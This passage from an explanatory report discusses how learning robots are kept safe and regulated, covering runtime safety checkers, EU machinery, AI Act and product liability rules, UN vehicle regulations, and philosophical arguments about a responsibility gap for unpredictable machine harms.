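The separate checker matters because any such approval depends on the simulation's assumptions. If the battery under the screw is intact in the simulation but already swollen in reality, a plan that passed the check could still start a fire. The checker can stop the robot only if it can detect the swelling. The project plans demonstrations with a disassembly robot, a group of warehouse robots, a ship with a lengthened hull and robots working with people. The goal listed on CORDIS is technology readiness level 4, which means validation in a laboratory, so even if the project succeeded,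 much work would remain before such robots entered ordinary workplaces. The report, which covers the period to June 2025, describes methods and tools but gives no measured safety results.

### European rules for machines that change

European law also limits what a learning machine may do without requiring its maker to predict everything. The main rules for robots are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. It has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy:

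- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must allow recording of data about its safety decisions, and the maker must ensure that the data lasts for one year.

The maker of any machine must set the limits of the machine's safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

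A maker can enforce a movement space with a checker like the one for the robot arm. A defined task is much harder to enforce, because a maker cannot list skills it has not yet discovered, like π0.7's skill with the air fryer. Record-keeping has a similar gap, because after a harmful handover investigators might find a year of data from the distance checker but nothing from the policy that chose the object.

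The regulation never defines self-evolving behaviour. According to Intertek (2025), a testing company, the term covers more than many technologists would assume. A narrow reading covers only machines that change in use, but a wide one might include a policy that learned before sale and stayed frozen afterwards. The wide reading can be expensive for manufacturers, because independent assessment is compulsory for safety components whose self-evolving behaviour comes from machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary. If a learned network detects people and triggers the brakes, its maker may need an outside body to approve it.

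The EU's AI Act deals more directly with learning after sale. A system that the Act classes as high-risk needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A provider that cannot predict a policy's behaviour can still decide in advance which weights may change, what data the policy may learn from and how far its test scores may fall. But these limits protect people only if they also rule out harmful changes that nobody predicted. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime.

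In 2026 the European Union changed how these rules apply to robots. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), takes machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements, including monitoring after sale, into the Machinery Regulation. Tech Policy Press reports that machinery was the only one of twelve product sectors moved in this way, so a surgical robot, for example, remains under the Act as a medical device. The Omnibus also drops a planned compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission will publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

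Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, an injured person seeking compensation must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. A court deciding whether the product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

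| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in other products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Makers of learning robots may therefore have to follow the rules on self-evolving behaviour for about a year and a half before the new monitoring duties apply to them. (The date for the Machinery Regulation comes from *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper by the automation company Pilz.)

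### UN rules for automated cars

The Machinery Regulation excludes cars, which need approval under vehicle law before sale in Europe. Many countries base their approvals on United Nations regulations. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires a maker to be able to identify the software in each approved car and check whether an update affects anything the approval covered. If it does, the maker must go back to the approval authority.

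This works well for frozen releases, but it would be impractical for a driving policy that received new weights every few minutes. UN negotiators have since written a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It relies on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough), audits of the maker, and monitoring on the road. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval first, and regulators step in when they find a defect, as they did with Waymo.

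### Who is to blame when nobody could predict the harm?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm that learning machines do. He reasoned that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do after it learns from experience, so they lack that control. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

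Makers can often estimate how frequently a robot will fail, even if they can't predict each failure, so his claim about prediction is too sweeping. They also choose its training data, speed limits and release date. If someone releases a robot knowing that it drops one pan in a hundred, it is fair to blame them for a scald, even if nobody could have predicted which pan it would drop.

Matthias's argument would also reward ignorance if blame depended only on what a maker actually knew. A company that skipped its tests could predict less than a careful rival, and would then deserve less blame for the same injury. A fairer standard includes what the maker could have found out with reasonable effort. That narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it, because even a careful maker could not foresee some harms.

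*Learning robots interacting with humans* (Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, 2008) cites Matthias but starts from the limits of inductive learning (inferring a general rule from examples). A robot can learn successfully only if certain background hypotheses about its task and surroundings are true. Because these hypotheses remain conjectures, there is a limit to how well anyone can predict or control the robot.

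A standard result from learning theory shows where such hypotheses come in. Suppose that a learner chooses among K possible rules, one of which is right, and picks any rule that fits all n examples. A rule with an error rate above ε fits them all with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). The chance that any such rule fits is therefore at most K·e^(−εn). To keep this below δ, the learner needs

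n ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,000 possible rules, about 990 examples are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 per cent. But the proof assumes that the right rule is among the 1,000 and that future situations come from the same source as the examples. More recordings from the same laundry cannot show that the next laundry will be similar. The result is also of little use for large networks, because the formula requires more than 3 trillion examples for 3 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers.

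Santoro and colleagues then examine how to assign responsibility for damage within these limits. They call for research to help people understand, anticipate and cope with robots' harmful errors. Their starting point suggests that how a maker handles the hypotheses it relies on is a more useful test for blame than whether it predicted the accident. Makers choose these hypotheses, so they can be responsible for choosing sensible ones, telling buyers about them and checking whether they still hold in use. A laundry that ignores a warning not to use the robot in the dark would share the blame.

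This approach is weak because nobody can list every hypothesis. A maker might warn about darkness but never think to say the robot assumes bleach and fabric softener come in bottles that look different. Suppose the robot slowly hands a worker the wrong bottle and the worker is hurt. If the maker had tested the robot with similar bottles and watched for trouble after sale, blaming the maker's engineers would be unfair. Under the new directive, the maker may have to pay anyway. That seems right, because the maker profits from the robot and can spread the cost over every robot it sells, while the injured worker can do neither.
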